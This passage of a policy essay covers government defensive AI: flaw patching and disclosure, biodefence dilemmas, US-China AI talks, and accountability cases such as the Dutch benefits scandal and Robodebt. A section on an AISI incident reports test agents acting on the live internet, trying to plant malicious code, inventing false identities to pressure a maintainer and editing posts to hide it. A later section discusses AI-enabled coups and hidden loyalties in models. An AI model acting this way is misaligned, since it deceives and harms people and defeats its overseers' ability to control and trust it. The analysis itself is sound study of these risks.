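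The example also leaves out new flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little or no programming skill now use AI to write software, some of which ends up in company systems and open-source projects. Suppose a program gains ten flaws a month. If an attacker finds each one immediately and the defender scans and repairs only at the end of the month, about five will be open on average, however good the defender's scanner is. Scanning each change before release would avoid most of this exposure.

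Attackers and defenders who use the same model will find many of the same flaws, so their discoveries may not be independent either. But a state with a much better, secret model could find flaws that nobody else can, which gives rivals a reason to want one too.

When repair is slow, an organisation can put several defences in an intruder's way and try to catch it before it gets past them all. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the risk of a breach then depends heavily on how fast the intruder is relative to the defender. For example, an intruder with an even chance of getting past each of ten defences before being noticed would get past them all about once in 1,000 attempts. If greater speed raised its chance at each defence to two in three, it would succeed about once in 58 attempts, and restoring the old odds would take 17 defences. According to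 the paper, it is uncertain whether AI will change the relative speeds of attack and defence, because many tactics on both sides are already fast.

None of this fully applies to biology, because defenders can't quickly immunise everyone. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to develop. It also notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences in how far military technologies favour attack or defence, with missiles probably favouring attack.

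However, states may not keep getting worse off as attackers' advantage grows. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they have to pay for large forces and fight large wars. A very big advantage makes war more likely but usually shorter and cheaper. This result is less reassuring for cyber conflict, where attacks are seldom decisive and the two sides can keep attacking each other for years.

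### EternalBlue and the decision to disclose

The NSA used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, for more than five years because it yielded so much intelligence, Nakashima and Timberg reported in the *Washington Post* in 2017. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit.

Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an NSA tool for exploiting that flaw. On 12 May, hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later linked the hackers to North Korea. WannaCry hit computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The NSA had kept the flaw secret for years, but the hospitals had also had 59 days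 to install the patch.

The United States already had a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and published its rules in November 2017. Agencies that want to use a flaw discuss it with those that would have to defend against it. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much intelligence it would provide. If they keep it secret, they must review the decision every year. The rules favour disclosure but allow exceptions, for instance when a supplier sold the flaw to the government on condition of secrecy. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had previously decided to keep. It didn't say how many it still had, so a rival can't tell whether it disclosed nearly all the flaws it knew about or only a small share.

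The British intelligence agency GCHQ also says it starts from the assumption that disclosing flaws is in the national interest. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in 2023 that some of these reports reach China's main civilian spy agency. The rule can therefore give government hackers flaws to exploit, as well as helping officials organise repairs.

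AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret, because it makes others more likely to find them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 per cent of a secret stock of flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent for a different set of flaws. At a constant 5.7 per cent a year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is 25 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, it is 67 per cent, and if AI raised the yearly rate to 50 per cent, it would be 97 per cent.

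Disclosing software flaws by default also signals that a government cares about defence, because it gives up flaws it could have used in attacks. Buchanan recommends disclosure partly for that reason. But a rival can't check that a government has disclosed everything. Disclosure also adds to the repair backlog, and an organisation that takes months to install patches may be in more danger after a flaw is announced than before.

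### When biodefence looks like a weapons programme

Biodefence often requires scientists to handle the pathogens they are defending against. On 4 September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed three secret American projects in the *New York Times*. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, though it made only harmless bacteria. Another Pentagon agency planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

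The government said all three projects were defensive. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows work on dangerous agents for protective purposes, but it bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Some critics thought the bomblet violated that ban. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members make to reassure one another. Six weeks before the article appeared, it had rejected a plan for inspections.

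It is hard to show that these projects led any other country to build weapons. But suspicion seems to have helped sustain the earlier Soviet biological weapons programme. Although the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet programme official who later moved to America, said he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was secretly continuing.

AI creates new versions of this problem. A government needs examples of disguised pathogens to test whether its software can recognise them. Designing a few on a computer gives some evidence. Making them in a laboratory would give better evidence but could look exactly like weapons development. A model that predicts which mutations would let a virus evade a vaccine is useful to vaccine makers but could also help someone design a weapon. Even a vaccine can look threatening if a country keeps it secret,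 because that country could release the pathogen with less risk to its own people.

Governments can do the safer parts of this work openly, with harmless substitutes and foreign scientists present. But publishing exactly which disguised sequences defeat a detector would help an attacker, so a government could publish the type, location and scale of its work and keep the sequences secret.

### Criminals and AI companies

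Security dilemmas depend on fear of attack, so they don't apply to ordinary criminals. A gang that extorts money from hospitals doesn't fear being attacked by one, and better patching won't provoke it, though it may move on to an easier victim. Governments therefore have little reason to hold back defences against crime. However, powerful tools do spread between states and criminals. The WannaCry ransomware used a tool built for American spies, and both criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release as a program for testing defences.

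Government demand for defensive tools could also speed up AI development in general, but the spending is probably too small to matter much at present. If governments bought $500 million of defensive tools a year from a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, they would provide 1 per cent of that revenue.

Arguments from defence may have more influence. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said keeping American AI laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said China was buying few of the American chips it was allowed to buy, as it tries to develop its own. A Chinese official can call that effort defensive too, since Washington can't withhold chips that China makes itself. This competition looks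 much more like an arms race than health agencies' monitoring of sewage does.

### Favouring tools that mainly protect

Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related approach, d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants people to build quickly but favour technology that protects people without giving anyone power over others, such as more secure software and systems that clean indoor air.

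One way to apply this is to ask what harm a hostile state could do with a copy of the tool. It could do little harm with an air filter, a sewage laboratory, a program rewritten in a language that prevents memory errors, or a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers intended. But it could use a tool that finds software flaws to prepare attacks, so d/acc gives governments less guidance on these tools, where the security dilemma is worst.

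Governments can still change how people use these tools. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose each side finds half and the defender repairs a quarter of the flaws it finds in time. If a government pays for better scanners that both sides soon obtain, and each side then finds 90 per cent, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 44 to 70. If it instead pays for the people and tools to repair everything the defender already finds, the number falls to 25. Spending on repair also looks less threatening to other countries.

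The larger weakness is that companies are building general-purpose models whether or not governments favour defensive ones. Buterin acknowledged this in January 2025 and suggested also making those who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested, governments could prepare to cut the world's computing power for AI by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Rival states would have to trust one another to comply, which is especially hard in a security dilemma.

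### Sharing defences with other countries

Defences are easiest to share when they are useful only for protection. A patch for PHP protects hospitals in both China and France. But giving both countries a frontier model to find software flaws would also give them a better attack tool.

Disease surveillance in one country has for years helped protect others. Berke reports that Cambodia used to send samples to France and wait a month for results. With American help it built up its own testing, and its laboratories now report confirmed cases within hours. A flu virus caught early in Cambodia is less likely to reach its neighbours or the United States.

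A patch can still reveal the flaw it fixes to people who haven't installed it, so governments have to decide whom to warn first. If Washington warns only its allies, they can protect their networks sooner, but officials elsewhere may wonder whether the allies exploited the flaw in the meantime.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The Biden administration held formal talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The Trump administration held its first dialogue with China on AI in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Shortly afterwards, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November,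 Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The next day Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action.

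VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that promise. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said which actions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation hardly makes the decision, even though a human is involved.

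The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China objected. Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

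The incident channel is the most useful part of the agreement for defensive AI, because it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American test escaped into a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Washington could tell Beijing within hours that it was an accident and help stop it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel.

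Speed will be a problem, since OpenAI told Australia about its agent's intrusion into a Medicare portal about three months after it happened. China would also have to believe that an intrusion was an accident. A government that had attacked deliberately would have good reason to claim the same thing, so a message would be more convincing if it came with the agent's logs. But those logs might reveal how an advanced model works or which flaws it has found, and Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

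Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the US and China can agree on. China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard for either side to accept limits. He still sees the talks as a way to build confidence.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 members to agree a pact on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. He would need both Washington and Beijing to consent. If AISI's February estimate holds, AI models will be able to complete hacking tasks more than five times as long as they can now by the time of the Manchester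 summit.

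## Who is accountable when a government's defensive AI errs or is misused?

If a tax office wrongly accuses a parent of fraud, or a security program disconnects a nurse's computer by mistake, that person needs someone in their own government to answer for the error. A channel between Washington and Beijing does not help them. In the Netherlands and Australia, automated systems helped to harm hundreds of thousands of people over several years, even though government lawyers had warned of problems.

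### Four tests

A government is accountable for an AI tool if people outside the team running it can find out that the government uses it, get its decisions explained, contest them and have the tool stopped. Those people may be the ones affected, or a court, auditor or legislature acting for them. People can't ask for an explanation if they don't know the tool exists, and they will struggle to contest a decision that hasn't been explained.

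| Test | Biosurveillance | Cyberdefence | Regulatory oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| See that it is in use | Usually, because many programmes publish results | Partly, because agencies hide what they scan | Often not, especially in tax |
| Get a decision explained | Health officials can recheck the sample | Staff can, if the software keeps good logs | A company learns why it was fined, but rarely why it was inspected |
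| Contest it | Hard, but an alarm seldom names anyone | Employees can complain, while an outsider may not know whom to ask | Companies can appeal against fines, but rarely against being chosen |
| Have it stopped | Ministers or legislators can end the programme | The network's owner can switch it off and lose the protection | Courts can intervene, sometimes after years |

Biosurveillance raises fairly few accountability problems because a false measles alarm may cost a county only some overtime. In cyberdefence, a department can't hold a hearing before it disconnects a laptop, so people must be able to object soon afterwards. Regulatory oversight can harm individuals the most, and the two big failures both come from the closely related work of checking benefit claims.

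### What secrecy protects and what it hides

If a ministry published the exact rules its software uses to spot intruders, intruders would use them to avoid detection. Agencies have similar reasons to keep secret which flaws they have not fixed and which disguised genes their sequence checks miss.

But agencies can easily withhold more than they need to. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent two years seeking the code, model and training data of a system that scored welfare recipients in a big European city for fraud risk. The system used details such as their mental health history and the languages they spoke. Each year, the scores led to investigations of hundreds of people, few of whom knew the system existed.

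A government can usually reveal that a tool exists, what it is for, which law permits it and how often it is wrong without helping an attacker much. It can restrict the code and thresholds to people with security clearance. Inspectors inside a department can read the logs and interview staff, national auditors can compare departments, and legislators can question officials in private and cut the budget.

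Inspectors don't have to examine every decision. If an inspector checks 300 automated decisions at random and finds no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, a sample that size would contain no serious mistakes only about one time in twenty (0.99^300).

These reviewers often depend on the people they review. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate American departments from within. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Members of a closed committee who discover an abuse may not be allowed to tell voters, but the committee could at least publish how many tools it examined and how many it told the government to change.

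### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong. The model gave foreigners higher risk scores because one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the model gave no reasons for its scores.

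The punishment came from the authority's strict reading of the law. If a parent received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused to let her pay in instalments. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

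The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, most of them from low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's lawyers, concluded in a 2017 memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

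Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal, which seems right. If the authority had chosen applications at random, it would have checked fewer foreigners, but it could still have ruined a parent with a small gap in her records. The model would still have discriminated if the authority had reclaimed only the unproven €500, but the checks would have bankrupted far fewer people.

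Compensating the victims has been slow and expensive. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. That is nearly €158,000 per recognised victim, though the average victim had received about €40,400 after the main assessment. The total also covers items such as clearing debts, further damages and running the scheme.

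The agency in charge of redress had its own accountability problems:

- Its first check turned away 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised as victims. They make up about a third of all recognised victims.
- Courts ordered it 17,937 times to make a decision by a certain date, and it missed the date 14,083 times (79 per cent).
- At the end of 2025 it still had 8,703 objections to deal with.

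About 60 per cent of victims got exactly €30,000, the minimum payment, from the main assessment. A flat sum spares parents from proving every loss, but it can exceed what they lost. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) shows that by July 2026 ministers were answering questions about possible overcompensation. The government hopes to finish compensating everyone by the end of 2027.

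### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts with a program that did not use AI. The program compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office for each person with the income that person had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the program spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

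Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. They correctly reported all A$26,000 they earned. The program averages this to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so it calculates A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight they were on benefits.

A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of this, which it refunded. It also cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

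Nearly all of the fault lay in law and policy, since the program made the calculations officials had designed it to make. Lawyers at the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the law. The software increased the volume of cases. Staff used to look into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the automated scheme could start that many cases in a week. It also left recipients to disprove debts, often with payslips from years earlier.

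People could contest a Robodebt, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the question never reached the part of the tribunal that published its decisions, and the scheme continued for more than two years. A right to contest individual decisions doesn't ensure that anyone will stop a faulty tool. It would help if agencies had to publish the rulings they lose and explain what they will do about everyone else in the same position.

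In 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt recommended that the government tell people in plain language when it automates decisions about them, give them a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that a public body monitor and audit automated decisions.

### Why a human reviewer is often not enough

The most common safeguard is to have an official approve what the tool recommends. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect. The policies may also lead agencies to adopt poor tools, because it feels safe when a person makes the final decision. When the tool errs, the blame falls on the front-line official instead of the people who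 chose it.

Several experiments since then support him. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people to make predictions with the help of recommendations. Those who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra effort.

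*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports a European Commission test in which 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Officials don't always defer to algorithms. In an experiment shortly after the Dutch scandal, 1,345 civil servants showed no sign of relying too much on an algorithm, though the scandal may have made them unusually wary. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research, reports that judges followed one tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. In one study some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

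The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases in one American county. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the child was to end up in foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent among children in those families, although the teams did not investigate more families. Simulations suggested that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone.

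Grimon and Mills think it helped that the workers knew what the caller had just reported, which wasn't in the algorithm's data, and that they discussed each case as a group. The workers also understood what went into the score. A county epidemiologist who gets an alarm from sewage monitoring can similarly check it by calling hospitals, but an analyst on a night shift who sees only an AI's summary of an intrusion has nothing to check it against.

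Even a well-informed reviewer can fail when there are too many decisions to check. A reviewer who receives 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of every decision the strongest but slowest form of human control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) adds that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewer. A tax official who sees only the returns a model has flagged can't notice any that it missed.

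Agencies can make human review more useful with little extra work. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* finds that it matters whether people judge a case before or after they see the AI's assessment, so officials could record their own view first. An agency can also test its reviewers, as model testers do with graders, by mixing in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. If reviewers catch only three in ten, the agency shouldn't describe them as a safeguard.

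Researchers know much less about supervising AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks their work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is theoretical.

Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to show that the tool suits the decision and that its staff can oversee it effectively, and the public would get to review the case. This would slow adoption further. A few months' delay seems easy to justify for a model that can take away someone's income, but harder to justify for a scanner that looks for flaws in the agency's own code.

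### The rules now in force

American agencies follow two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers the use of AI. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test the tool beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer those affected a way to appeal. They are supposed to stop using a tool that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. M-25-22, which covers buying AI, directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and forbids suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

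Compliance is poor so far. Brookings found that agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025, and that more than 85 per cent of those already deployed lacked some of the required risk information. Some of the gaps may only have been late paperwork, since agencies had until April 2026 to document all the safeguards. AI.gov no longer gathers agencies' inventories and compliance plans in one place, so outsiders have to look for them agency by agency.

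The definition of "high-impact" AI also leaves a gap. Under President Biden, the stricter rules applied to AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, but they now apply when its output is the "principal basis" for one. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, including a tool that sorts threats for FBI field offices. The new wording was the reason in more than half of them. An agency can say that a tool is not the principal basis because a person makes the final decision, but Green considers that safeguard unreliable.

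The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits. A public body that uses such a system will have to assess how it affects people's rights, register it and assign competent staff to oversee it. The people affected will be able to ask for an explanation. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the National Law Review reported.

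The Act's rule on human oversight may be difficult to enforce. Overseers are expected to notice and respond to anomalies in a system's output, which according to *Better together* may include signs of unfairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to prove an official relied too much on a system when there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with.

Most defensive tools will fall outside these duties. The Act doesn't cover AI used only for defence or national security, and its preamble excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category for critical infrastructure. Software that analyses genetic sequences from sewage is not on the high-risk list, and a model that ranks factories for inspection probably isn't either. The Act is better suited to systems like the Dutch benefits model, which it would have covered.

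In Britain, central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. Each record covers what the tool does, what data it uses and who is responsible for it. This addresses the first test well where departments comply, but they had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog. Departments can leave out details that would endanger security. A scanner like the one in the Dromos pilot probably needs no record, since it makes no decisions about the public.

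A public register also can't show whether the safeguards work. According to one entry, caseworkers have the final say when they use Avola, a tool that helps them with benefit claims. But *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how a caseworker could assume that Avola simply applies the law, approve a wrong recommendation, and so deny someone a benefit they are entitled to.

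### When surveillance spreads to new purposes

Metagenomic sequencing of sewage also reads human DNA. Adalja and colleagues warn that it could capture sensitive genetic information about individuals, and that sewage can reveal how common HIV, sexually transmitted infections or drug use are in a community. Even if nobody identifies any individual, a neighbourhood can get a bad reputation, or the police can ask for the data.

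The danger depends greatly on the size of the group. A wastewater sample from a plant serving 500,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A sample from a hostel with 40 residents might cause trouble for all 40 if it contained traces of an illegal drug. Smaller sources, such as hospitals and aircraft, are also useful to biosurveillance programmes because a virus is less diluted there.

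A health agency can reduce this risk by setting a minimum number of people per sample and deleting human sequences before anyone stores the data. The mixed reads that reveal an engineered virus could contain part of a human gene, but a filter that deletes only wholly human reads would keep them. Adalja and colleagues want the federal government to set rules on privacy and oversight as surveillance expands. A law against using sewage data for policing would be a good start.

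Cyberdefence data are at least as tempting to misuse. To spot an intruder, software has to record who opened which file and when. A minister could use the same logs to find out which official spoke to a journalist.

### When an agent goes beyond its orders

In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks when some of the agents began acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

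In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

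Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent posted messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to complete a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that there was no legitimate solution. AISI had switched off the companies' misuse filters and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It admits it did not reconsider this access quickly enough as models improved.

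The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring didn't detect it until 28 July because the evaluation had no live monitoring. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and plans to have METR review the incident independently.

A ministry's defensive agent could go wrong in much the same way. Suppose it is told to get a flaw fixed in an open-source program. It writes a good patch, but the maintainer is on holiday, so the agent invents three users to demand a faster release. The official who gave the agent the task and internet access should be accountable for this deception, and the ministry should name that official before the agent starts. The company that trained the model also has some responsibility, particularly if it knew the model tended to behave this way and did not warn its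 customers.

### When the people in charge are the danger

An agent that obeys every order is also a risk if the wrong person gives the orders. In 1972 an aide to President Nixon gave the head of the American tax service a list of hundreds of the president's political opponents and asked him to investigate them, but he refused. If an AI model scored people for audit, an aide might need only one compliant engineer to raise the opponents' scores, and the change could be hard to find among thousands of variables.

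Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make it easier to seize power. Anyone attempting this has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse or tell the press. AI could replace those people with systems loyal to a few leaders. Someone might also keep the most powerful capabilities for a small group, or build a hidden loyalty into a model that could then spread through government and the army before anyone noticed.

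Their main scenarios involve AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as cyberattack and planning, which is far beyond the tools most agencies have. But defensive tools would still help a would-be autocrat get started. For example, a system that can isolate any government computer to stop an intruder can also lock the electoral commission out of its own machines.

Davidson and colleagues want models that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to strong AI for more than one branch of government. For a network-defence system, this might mean that isolating a court or parliament requires approval from that institution as well as from a minister. Waiting for a second approval could be too slow, since an intruder may need only three hours. The institution could keep its own official on call, which would mean paying another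 salary and accepting perhaps a few minutes' delay.

A model designed to refuse improper orders may also refuse legitimate ones by mistake. In a real emergency, for example, it might misclassify a lawful order to cut off a ministry's network as part of a coup. Narrow rules on when the model can refuse reduce that risk, but the agency still needs staff who can do the job by hand.

### Should a supplier's terms restrain an elected government?

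Companies can also write limits into their contracts. Anthropic, for example, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of Claude.

The democratic case against such limits is strong. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and legislatures and courts exist to decide what the state may do. A supplier that can veto lawful operations has power that nobody elected it to hold, and its reasons for using that power might shift from good ones to commercial ones. If a contract clause stops a tool from working in the middle of an attack, the people harmed have no way to hold the company to account.

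On the other side, a company doesn't have to sell its product for every purpose, and the government can buy from someone else. The company may also know better than the customer where its model is unreliable. "Lawful" is a weak limit when the law is older than the technology. American agencies, for example, can buy some kinds of personal data without a warrant. That mattered less when analysts had to read the data themselves, but an AI system could combine millions of people's movements and purchases into individual profiles. Until legislators decide whether to allow this, the supplier's terms may be the only explicit limit on it.

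In practice, a company's terms of use are a fragile limit on governments. The company may not be able to see how an agency uses its model on a classified network, and it can loosen its terms to win a contract, as Anthropic had already done to some extent for national security customers. If it refuses to loosen them, a competitor may accept the work. Davidson and colleagues would like developers and governments to agree on terms that rule out using AI to seize power. Such terms would work better if all the leading companies adopted them.

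A supplier's terms are best seen as a stopgap. They are easiest to defend when the company publishes them, keeps them few and specific, and settles them before an agency relies on the model. A company can also justify banning a use more easily when its model is too unreliable for the task than when it dislikes the policy. A legislature that wants to forbid mass surveillance with AI can pass a statute that binds every supplier and agency. The statute would survive a change of contractor, and citizens could ask a court to enforce it.
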